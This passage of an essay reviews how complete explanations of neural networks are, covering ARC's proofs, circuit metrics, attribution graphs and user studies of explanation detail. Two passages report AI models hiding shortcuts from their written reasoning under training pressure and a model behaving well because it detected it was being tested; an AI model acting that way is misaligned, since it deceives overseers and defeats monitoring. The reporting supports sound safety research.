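- that the multiples in the other two regions are equal to within about one part in 2,000 (22 bits)

These checks predict the error rate almost exactly, so little surprise remains, and the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection during training, so it considers the network fully understood.

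The next network has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and believes it "more-or-less" understands the network.

ARC couldn't completely explain a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, up to the one before last, and others compute the largest number with one recent entry left out. Using these ideas, ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have too many connections to separate, and ARC couldn't derive the network's accuracy from what it knew. A list of regions wouldn't help either, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so the list would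 soon be longer than the list of weights.

ARC now concentrates on an easier goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as estimating a network's average output from its structure more accurately than by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that does this for wide networks with random weights, without running them. This is an advance, but these networks are untrained, so they contain no learned algorithm to explain.

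ARC also no longer requires that people be able to understand the explanation. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it.

### Does a shorter explanation have to leave more out?

With a fixed understanding of a network, shortening a proof usually weakens its guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this tension, but add that a good explanation improves the best available combinations of proof length and guarantee. For example, the refinement by Gross and colleagues doubled a guarantee without extra computation, the new account of the permutation networks gave useful guarantees where an earlier one gave none, and the best explanation of ARC's circuit is exact and requires by far the least computation.

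The improvement can't continue forever, since no exact description can be shorter than the shortest program for the model. The limit is known for the circuit because Hilton designed it and knows that there is no more structure to find. Nobody knows the limit for the transformers that find the largest number. Gross and colleagues attribute their weak guarantees to gaps in their understanding, while ARC blames the demand for proof. Both are probably partly right. ARC's heuristic explanation, which roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, came much closer to the true accuracy, so some of the shortfall comes from the standard of proof. The copying step shows that some understanding is missing too.

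Whether any trained network has been explained completely depends on what an explanation may leave out. The proof by Wu and colleagues guarantees that at least one of the permutation networks gives the right answer for all 14,400 pairs. However, it shows only that the differences between the real network and the idealised one are too small to matter, and doesn't explain them. The 10-parameter network comes closest to being completely explained, because ARC's explanation accounts even for how often the network makes mistakes. But that explanation covers only the network's accuracy. Like the one-sentence rule for the loan model, it doesn't give the scores behind each answer, which require the weights.

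## How much of a large network do current explanations account for?

Nobody has explained a whole language model as thoroughly as ARC explained its 10-parameter network. Researchers who study large models usually pick one behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb, and look for the circuit that produces it. The resulting explanation leaves out nearly everything else the model can do and may not cover all of the chosen behaviour.

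The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the park, and Bob threw the ball to". The model correctly prefers "Alice" to "Bob". Wang and colleagues traced this preference to a circuit of about two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word of a text to another.

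### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model when researchers ablate every other part, replacing its activity with a neutral value. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, so the rest of the model can't do the task without it. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

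Researchers now often express the first two as numbers. They choose a measure m of how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these formulas:

Faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

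"Nothing" stands for the model with all the parts under study ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Lower completeness is better because the score measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so a 0 means that the circuit left out no part that contributes to it.

We can treat the three terms of the loan formula (income, history and the debt penalty) as the parts of a network, with the income and history terms as the circuit. We ablate a term by setting it to zero. An applicant with a steady income, a clean history and no high debt scores 4. For this applicant, the circuit alone gives 4 points and the penalty term alone gives none, so the circuit gets perfect scores of 1 and 0.

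A circuit can be faithful without being complete if the model has a backup. Suppose the lender calculates the income points on two computers and uses the second only when the first fails. A circuit that includes the first computer but not the second gives the right points, so it is faithful. But if someone unplugs the first computer, the second takes over and the points don't change, so the completeness score for the income points is 1 instead of 0.

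GPT-2's circuit has backups of this kind. Heads called name movers normally copy the right name to the output, and other heads compensate when researchers disable them. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that when they stopped other parts of the model from compensating, disabling the name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.16, while disabling the backups reduced it by 0.60. When other parts could compensate, the reductions were 0.14 and 0.74, which would make the backups seem more important.

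### Two hundred neurons

Some recent circuits do very well on the first two tests. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the neurons by their contribution to this choice on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

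About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Earlier researchers had thought neurons were a poor unit for circuits, but Arora and colleagues found that much of the problem was where people had measured them. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when Arora and colleagues used each neuron's own activity instead of the layer's output, which mixes the neurons together.

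The scores measure only what the neurons contribute, because the attention heads ran normally in every test. The sentences also followed only four fixed templates. A list of 200 neurons shows where part of a calculation happens, but someone still has to work out what each neuron does.

### When a part does better than the whole

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give a much fuller account of a single behaviour. They gave language models a list of up to twelve sentences, each followed by a label, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The models then had to label a new sentence. Because the labels were arbitrary, the models could learn the rule only from the list.

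According to Gao and Gao, heads in the middle layers give each label a record of the kind of sentence before it. About ninety later heads, called readers, compare the new sentence with these records and copy the labels that match. The readers are biased toward labels near the end of the list, and about two dozen "brake" heads counter this by suppressing whichever label came last.

To measure how much this account covers, the researchers replaced the outputs of all 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B except the ones they had identified. The table gives the resulting margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 0.55 makes the right label about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

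| Heads kept | Margin with symbol labels (foo, bar) | Margin with rare-word labels (zorp, quil) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep "about 60%" of the margin. The figures in the table give 49 percent for the symbols and 59 percent for the rare words. The faithfulness formula above, which subtracts what the model does with no heads, gives 59 and 51 percent respectively. By either measure, the circuit does far better than a random set of heads but leaves out a large part of the behaviour.

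The test is also easier than it sounds, because Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Everything before that ran normally, including the steps that attach records to the labels. Their evidence for those steps comes from other experiments, in which they moved activity from one prompt to another.

The larger circuit adds 110 heads found while studying labels with real meanings, and it does much better than the whole model, with a faithfulness of about 2.3 for both kinds of label. This is possible because many of the heads it leaves out push the output away from the right answer. The same can happen in the loan model. An applicant with two good marks, high debt and no collateral scores 1, but the income and history terms alone give her 4, so a circuit made of those two terms has a faithfulness of 4.

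A part that lowers the score can be useful. The penalty keeps the lender from approving risky loans. When Gao and Gao disabled the 24 brakes they had identified, the margin nearly tripled, but the model became biased towards the label it had just seen.

Gao and Gao's conclusion that the 189-head circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates seems too generous. For symbol labels, the omitted heads lower the margin by 0.89, which is more than the intact model's whole margin, so predicting how strongly the model will favor a label requires accounting for them. The circuit explains how the model can find the right answer better than it explains how confident the model is.

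Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two common ways of summarising faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. One adds up the faithfulness scores, which rewards circuits that outperform the model, while the other adds up the scores' distances from 1, which penalises such circuits. The second makes more sense if the goal is to explain the model rather than improve it.

### What goes in place of the missing parts

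Every score above also depends on the value that replaces the ablated parts. In the loan example, we set them to zero. If we instead use each term's average over all 16 kinds of applicant, an ablated good mark adds 1 point and an ablated penalty subtracts 0.75. For the applicant who scores 4, the circuit of income and history then has a faithfulness of 0.73 and a completeness of 0.27, even though neither the model nor the circuit has changed.

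Gao and Gao found much larger differences. When they replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit retained none of its ability and did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. They attribute this to the replacement values being so unlike the usual ones that the later layers could no longer work properly. The circuit did well only with values from similar prompts that used the same pair of labels. Mixing up the label pairs in an early version of their test was alone enough to move the results by up to a full point of margin.

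This makes the 60 percent figure hard to interpret. A head whose values are replaced with those from similar prompts still supplies whatever the prompts have in common, such as the information that the task is to choose a label. The test therefore measures how much of the choice between two labels the circuit explains when the rest of the model is already set up for the task.

Researchers can also be strict or lenient about what counts as part of the circuit. Some methods select individual connections between components, but many tests then keep every outgoing connection of any component with a selected connection. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping these extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

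### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a circuit with excellent scores may not be the only one that performs the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for one circuit after another for the task with the two names, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all the connections in either, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. They repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, which together used 7,382 different connections. Only 11 of these appeared in all 20 circuits.

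This can happen in the loan model if we consider only applicants with two good marks and no high debt. The income term alone gives them 2 points, which is enough for approval, and so does the history term. These two circuits have no parts in common, and each gets every decision right. But each gives only half of the true score of 4, so a stricter measure that compared scores would show that neither is the whole explanation.

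The choice of measure made a similar difference in GPT-2, where some of the variety among circuits came from requiring too little of them. With one search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6 percent of their connections in the first group and 34 percent in the second.

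Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many separate mechanisms for the task and no essential core, but their own results make this less certain. The 11 connections shared by all 20 circuits were enough by themselves to choose the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and just three of them were enough 86.7 percent of the time. When the researchers excluded those three, they could find good circuits only after splitting the task in two according to the order of the names. This suggests that the combined task has a small core, although the model can do each half without it.

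Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a different conclusion from similar evidence. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by producing "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". Circuits extracted using common tokens (words or pieces of words) looked different from those extracted using rare ones, but each kind worked about as well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

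They interpret this as a search picking one of many equivalent sets of connections for the same underlying calculation. This fits their copying task well, but they did not test whether it holds for GPT-2 and the two names. In both cases, a circuit diagram from a single search can accurately describe one way the model could do the task but omit other parts that do the same work. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which seems a sensible precaution.

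### Proofs about circuits

Researchers usually test circuits on a limited set of examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software to prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region, such as all the images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. They give the network and the circuit the same input, and the software tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount across the region.

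They used four small image classifiers. When they searched for circuits in the usual way, by testing on sample images, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits also held throughout the region, depending on the classifier. When they required a proof at each step of the search, all the circuits held and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average size rose from about 13 neurons to 16. But finding each circuit took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

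They can also remove some of the arbitrariness of ablation by proving that a circuit works with any values the missing parts could take for inputs in the region, rather than with one chosen replacement value. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits they had found by replacing the missing parts with zeros or averages met this standard.

Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" has several meanings. Suppose a lender's formula contains one term that always adds 5 points and another that always subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the decisions, so a search that tests parts one at a time would keep both, even though removing both together changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which a simple search is guaranteed to avoid this mistake, and a slower method for approximating the smallest circuit.

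These guarantees are much stronger than good scores on a sample, but they apply only inside the chosen region. They also don't make a circuit unique, since two circuits can be equally small. The software can't yet handle networks close to the size of a modern language model.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, introduced another approach in March 2025 in the papers *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons using a much larger set of patterns, only a few of which are active at any time. They call these patterns features, and one might be active whenever a text is about Texas. Features in this sense are learned, unlike inputs such as income or debt.

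An attribution graph shows how the learned features affected each other and the output for one prompt. In Anthropic's example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" to a group of features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

The replacement model doesn't imitate the original perfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes. Each one supplies the difference between what the original computed at that point and what the learned features account for. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, as it is for an attribution that obeys the completeness axiom. The loan applicant might similarly receive a letter that lists 2 points for income, −2.6 for debt and −0.4 for "other". The total of −1 would be correct, but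 the letter wouldn't explain where the −0.4 came from.

Anthropic uses two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the influences on each node that come from learned features or input words, weighted by how much each node matters to the output. It should be close to 1, unlike the completeness of a circuit. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. It is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If 80 percent of the influence at each step comes from known sources, the completeness score is 0.8, but only 64 percent of the influence along a two-step path avoids error nodes, and 33 percent along a five-step path.

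Without the error nodes, Anthropic's largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original model roughly half the time. Anthropic also estimated that its graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even those graphs didn't explain why an attention head focused on one word and not another, because the first version of the method took the heads' behaviour as given. Anthropic published an extension in July 2025 that traces this as well.

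Circuits made of neurons don't need error nodes, because the neurons are the model's own parts. Arora and colleagues repeated the study of capitals in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by changing the activity of these neurons. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to learned features.

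### A better vocabulary

An explanation can become both more complete and easier to understand if it divides the network differently. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of describing the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One describes the most active individual neurons. The other uses principal components, which are patterns of activity across all the neurons in a layer. The first component is the pattern that varies most from image to image, and each later component is the pattern that varies most after allowing for the earlier ones.

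Combinations of neurons might be easier to describe than single neurons. Suppose dogs raise the activity of two neurons equally, while cats raise the first and lower the second by the same amount. Neither neuron has a simple description, but their sum responds only to dogs and their difference only to cats.

Dey and colleagues measured completeness by how much of a layer's variation a few components captured, and by how much the network's accuracy fell without them. The most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks (2019)* had treated the difficulty of interpreting principal components as a major obstacle to using them. The user study is a useful correction to that view, at least for AlexNet.

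Dey and colleagues' result concerns explanations that cover only part of a layer. In these explanations, a poor choice of units can waste space and the reader's attention. The best units probably depend on the network. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons in Llama could be as small as circuits of learned features.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out information or shortcuts that the model used. People may still take it for a full explanation of the answer because it is easy to read and needs no special tools.

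Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The written reasoning had become a less complete account of what the model did, and anyone who judged the model by it would have thought the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

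### Is full reverse engineering a sensible aim?

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons why even a nearly complete account seems "far out of reach". Networks store many overlapping features in the same neurons. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Replacement models leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Newer models also carry out long tasks using outside tools, so researchers have much more to explain than a single answer.

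Google DeepMind's team argues that a partial understanding is often enough. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed never to misbehave in the tests, but it had become better at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. They didn't need a circuit or a list of learned features. The Google DeepMind team therefore wants researchers to judge interpretability methods by how well they solve practical problems, not by how small their errors are.

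*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares partial methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. It likens full understanding to using a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing and can reveal that the programmer's assumptions were wrong from the start. Full understanding should also be more likely to carry over to future models, because researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it will stop working.

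The reply also argues that the field is making progress. The GPT-2 circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it didn't cover the neurons. OpenAI has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Those circuits still work when researchers replace the rest of the model with averages over the whole training text, whereas Gao and Gao's circuit failed a similar test with ordinary text. But OpenAI found them in new models that it had trained to have few connections. The reply acknowledges that it's still a guess whether anyone can do the same for existing models, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

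One reader objected that no person could hold every detail of a large model in their head. Looking up only the parts relevant to each question wouldn't solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The brakes and backups described above make this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Another reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, defended the older ambition by arguing that scientists such as Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would be useful for.

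The evidence so far favours Google DeepMind's view of what is feasible. The best circuits cover simple behaviours in short, artificial texts, and even there they omit important parts. But some questions need a nearly complete explanation, especially whether a model would ever behave in a certain way. In the Claude example, for instance, subtracting the pattern showed that the reassuring result was wrong but only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so nobody knows how far the true rate of misbehaviour is from 8 percent.

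## Do people understand a model better when they are told more?

A loan applicant will probably spend only a few minutes on her refusal letter. If the lender makes the letter more complete, she may understand less, because the additions can make the part she needs harder to find. Experiments on how much to tell people have given conflicting results, partly because they tested different things. In some, participants had to describe how a model works, while in others they had to predict its output or notice its mistakes.

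### Seventeen people and a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender to test how soundness and completeness affect what people learn from an explanation. Each participant named five artists. The system searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening was most similar, and picked 20 artists those users often played. Each of 100 decision trees then predicted whether the participant would like each artist's popular songs, and the system recommended the eight songs with the most positive predictions.

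The 17 participants had no background in computer science. They listened to their songs with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Each person received explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness.

| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
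|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Four of the real 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | Four of the real 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also got a full list of the song features the system could use, such as tempo and loudness. The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

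People given the fullest explanations got three of the four highest scores, probably including the top one, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. High soundness alone did not help. People who saw the real trees but little else were among those who understood the system worst, and the two groups who saw the real trees expressed about twice as many questions and doubts as the other two.

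One participant given the one-feature tree couldn't see why the system kept returning to loudness and ignored everything else. The group given this tree had the second-highest average score for understanding and was the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort, but its members also gave the three lowest trust ratings. They correctly judged the explanation of the song choice to be unsound, and also doubted that it was complete. Participants in general gave soundness and completeness nearly the same rating.

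A study of seventeen people can't establish much. Each group had four or five members, and if the explanations had made no difference, some group would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12 percent of the time. The scoring also favours longer explanations, because someone with a flow chart can earn points by repeating it, even if they can't predict the next song. The study does suggest that untrained people can absorb a lot of detail when they have up to two hours and a researcher keeps asking them questions.

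### Seeing the whole price formula

A much larger set of experiments found that more detail can do harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two models gave the same prices for almost all the test apartments, and everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, so the groups differed only in what they learned about the model.

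In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then looked at 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A control group had no model. The table shows the average errors for the ten ordinary apartments among the 12 new ones. The average price in the market was $1.2 million.

| What people saw | Error in predicting the model | Error in estimating the price |
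|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

Both visible models were complete explanations by Gilpin's definition, since anyone with a calculator could work out every prediction. Seeing the weights of the two-feature model reduced people's errors in predicting it by more than a third. But people who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model predicted the model worse than the other groups did. They probably didn't do the arithmetic, which takes eight multiplications per apartment.

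The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms and a single bedroom in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced it far too high. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, and their average estimate was about $125,000 higher. The researchers had expected them to catch the mistake more often. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

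In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, the disadvantage disappeared. This time participants estimated every price themselves before they saw any model and revised their estimates afterwards.

### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. One is information overload, in the sense of clutter competing for attention rather than straining memory. Someone busy reading a formula may not notice that the apartment is strange, whereas people in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment carefully. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction in front of them. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed more accurately, and because the model's predictions for the odd apartments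 were too high, so were their guesses.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation by itself. The researchers used only the two-feature model and removed the guessing step, so there was no guess to anchor on. They also showed half the participants a message that marked odd apartments as possible outliers. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the average estimates were:

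| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Message about outliers | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

The gap remained without the anchor and closed when the message drew people's attention to the apartment, as the overload explanation predicts. But the researchers didn't record what people looked at or thought. And if clutter was the problem, mistakes should have been harder to catch with eight weights than with two, yet the number of features had no strong effect. Perhaps a price seems more justified when people can see where it comes from. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, though in the second they didn't.

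Whatever the cause, a loan officer could make the same mistake. He can use the formula to confirm that the refused applicant's score is 2 − 3 = −1, but after doing so he may not check whether the 1 for high debt is correct.

### Some details cost more than others

Length is a crude measure of how hard an explanation is to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of complexity separately. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

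People took about 10 seconds longer to answer when the rules went from two lines to ten, and more than 20 seconds longer when the number of newly defined concepts went from one to five. Repeating the same conditions in more of the rules made little difference. To the researchers' surprise, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when they defined it once and referred to it by name.

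A lender explaining the loan model faces a similar choice. It could define "unsecured exposure" as high debt without collateral and use the term throughout its letter. These results suggest that it should write "high debt and no collateral" each time, even if the letter gets longer.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people with harder rules probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found hints that accuracy fell as explanations got longer, but the effects on time were much stronger. Lage and colleagues also analysed only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, whereas a lender can't exclude applicants who find its letter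 too difficult.

### Doctors, analysts and empty explanations

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations as they diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone. They then received an AI system's diagnosis, followed by its probability for each possible diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour, and finally a map of the system's uncertainty about that location.

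The extra detail didn't significantly change how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. Their reported stress rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the tumour's location appeared, but the final and most detailed stage was not significantly more stressful than the bare diagnosis. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the ratings. The study doesn't give the clinicians' accuracy at each stage, so we can't tell whether they diagnosed better with more explanation.

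Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that clinicians relied too much on the system when it was confident. They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for high-confidence predictions, which was statistically significant, and by 8.7 points for low-confidence predictions, which was not. The two p-values were probably swapped in the table, since the study's other comparisons are about equally precise for both groups and the larger fall would be expected to be the significant one. If they were swapped, the study is not evidence of overreliance. However, Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues, which found that overly detailed explanations from a clinical system increased trust but also made people rely on it too much, while short or absent explanations had the opposite effects.

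Details can also increase people's trust in a system without making them feel that they understand it better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made claims about a dataset. Some participants saw the code behind the analysis, some saw citations linking claims to the analysis, and some saw neither. On average, they rated their understanding of the system 2.40 with citations, 1.47 with code and 1.00 with neither, and the difference between the last two was not significant. Yet the code, which was close to full disclosure of the analysis, raised the chatbot's perceived reliability almost as much as citations did.

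An uninformative explanation can be worse than none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people who received useful explanations, "placebic" ones (which look like explanations but carry no useful information) or none. After a practice session, their average error was 2.52 with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The groups' satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly, so a designer who only asked about satisfaction might not have noticed which explanations worked.

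### Why a partial explanation can feel complete

Psychologists have found that how complete an explanation feels depends on things other than how much it covers. People may therefore not notice when an explanation leaves out something important, and so not know to ask for more.

In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani (2018) observe that every explanation could go further, since any cause has causes of its own. They propose that people judge an explanation complete when they can picture it as a single possibility, called a mental model. A chain such as "being outside made you breathe in pollen, and the pollen made you sneeze" needs only one mental model, but "being outside made you sneeze, and having a cold made you sneeze" needs two, because the two causes need not occur together.

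The two experiments used made-up objects, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about real ones. In the second, 50 people rated explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Chains averaged 3.26, explanations with two separate causes 2.83, and explanations in which one cause had two separate effects 2.64. A chain needs more than one step to have this advantage. In the first experiment, two-step chains scored 3.56 and one-step chains 2.71.

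The differences are modest and come from made-up devices, not loan decisions, but the theory suggests how a refusal letter could mislead without saying anything false. "Your high debt took your score below the cut-off, so we refused you" is a chain, and will probably feel complete. "Your high debt counted against you, and so did your lack of collateral" covers more of the model but may feel less complete. The lender could avoid this by describing the interaction as a chain that mentions both features: "High debt without collateral took your score below the cut-off."

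Technical language can also hide a gap in an explanation. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, such as that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can result in light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" made these explanations more satisfying, though no easier to understand. Jargon invented by the researchers also made them more satisfying. Participants seemed to assume that the unfamiliar words filled the gap. Jargon did not make explanations more satisfying when they already described each step.

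A lender could exploit this by writing to an applicant that it refused her because her "composite risk index" was below the "acceptance threshold". If the index is just the model's score, she learns only that her score was too low.

Cruz and Lombrozo also found a partial remedy. When people had to explain the phenomenon themselves, or answer a follow-up question about it, they became less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon and noticed more of the gaps. People who had read jargon but didn't use it in their own explanations were especially bad at predicting how good others would find those explanations. A lender could therefore test its letter better by asking some readers to predict another applicant's result than by asking them whether the letter was clear.

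Experts don't always understand what persuades them either. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), 32 participants learned whether a model's results had matched those of a clinical trial on similar patients. Their confidence rose when the results matched and fell when they didn't, although the changes were statistically significant in only one of three scenarios. Twenty participants couldn't correctly describe this check or weren't sure what it was. Relying on it may still have been sensible, since a failed check is a reason for doubt even for someone who doesn't know how it works.

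People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a complete explanation has left something out. Kulesza's participants had the full list of features on paper, yet every one of them at some point thought the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. The loan applicant might likewise suspect that her age or address counted against her. If a list of features is complete, the lender should say so.

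### Matching the explanation to the task

The results of the two main experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things. Kulesza's participants had to describe a system, and a fuller description gave them more to say. The apartment experiments tested whether people could use a description while also judging a price.

Full disclosure helps people predict a model's output if the calculation is short enough for them to do, as it was with two features and is with the loan formula. To catch the model's errors, people have to look closely at the case itself, and a model on the same screen can distract them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases and asking for their own estimate before they see the model. A loan officer could likewise check an applicant's debts before looking at her score.

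Correcting a model takes more knowledge of how it works. In an earlier study, Kulesza and colleagues found that people controlled a recommender better as they understood it better, though a human instructor had taught them how it worked. The effort of learning also matters. Kulesza and colleagues cite research by Bunt and colleagues in which users with no direct control over a system showed very little interest in explanations of it.

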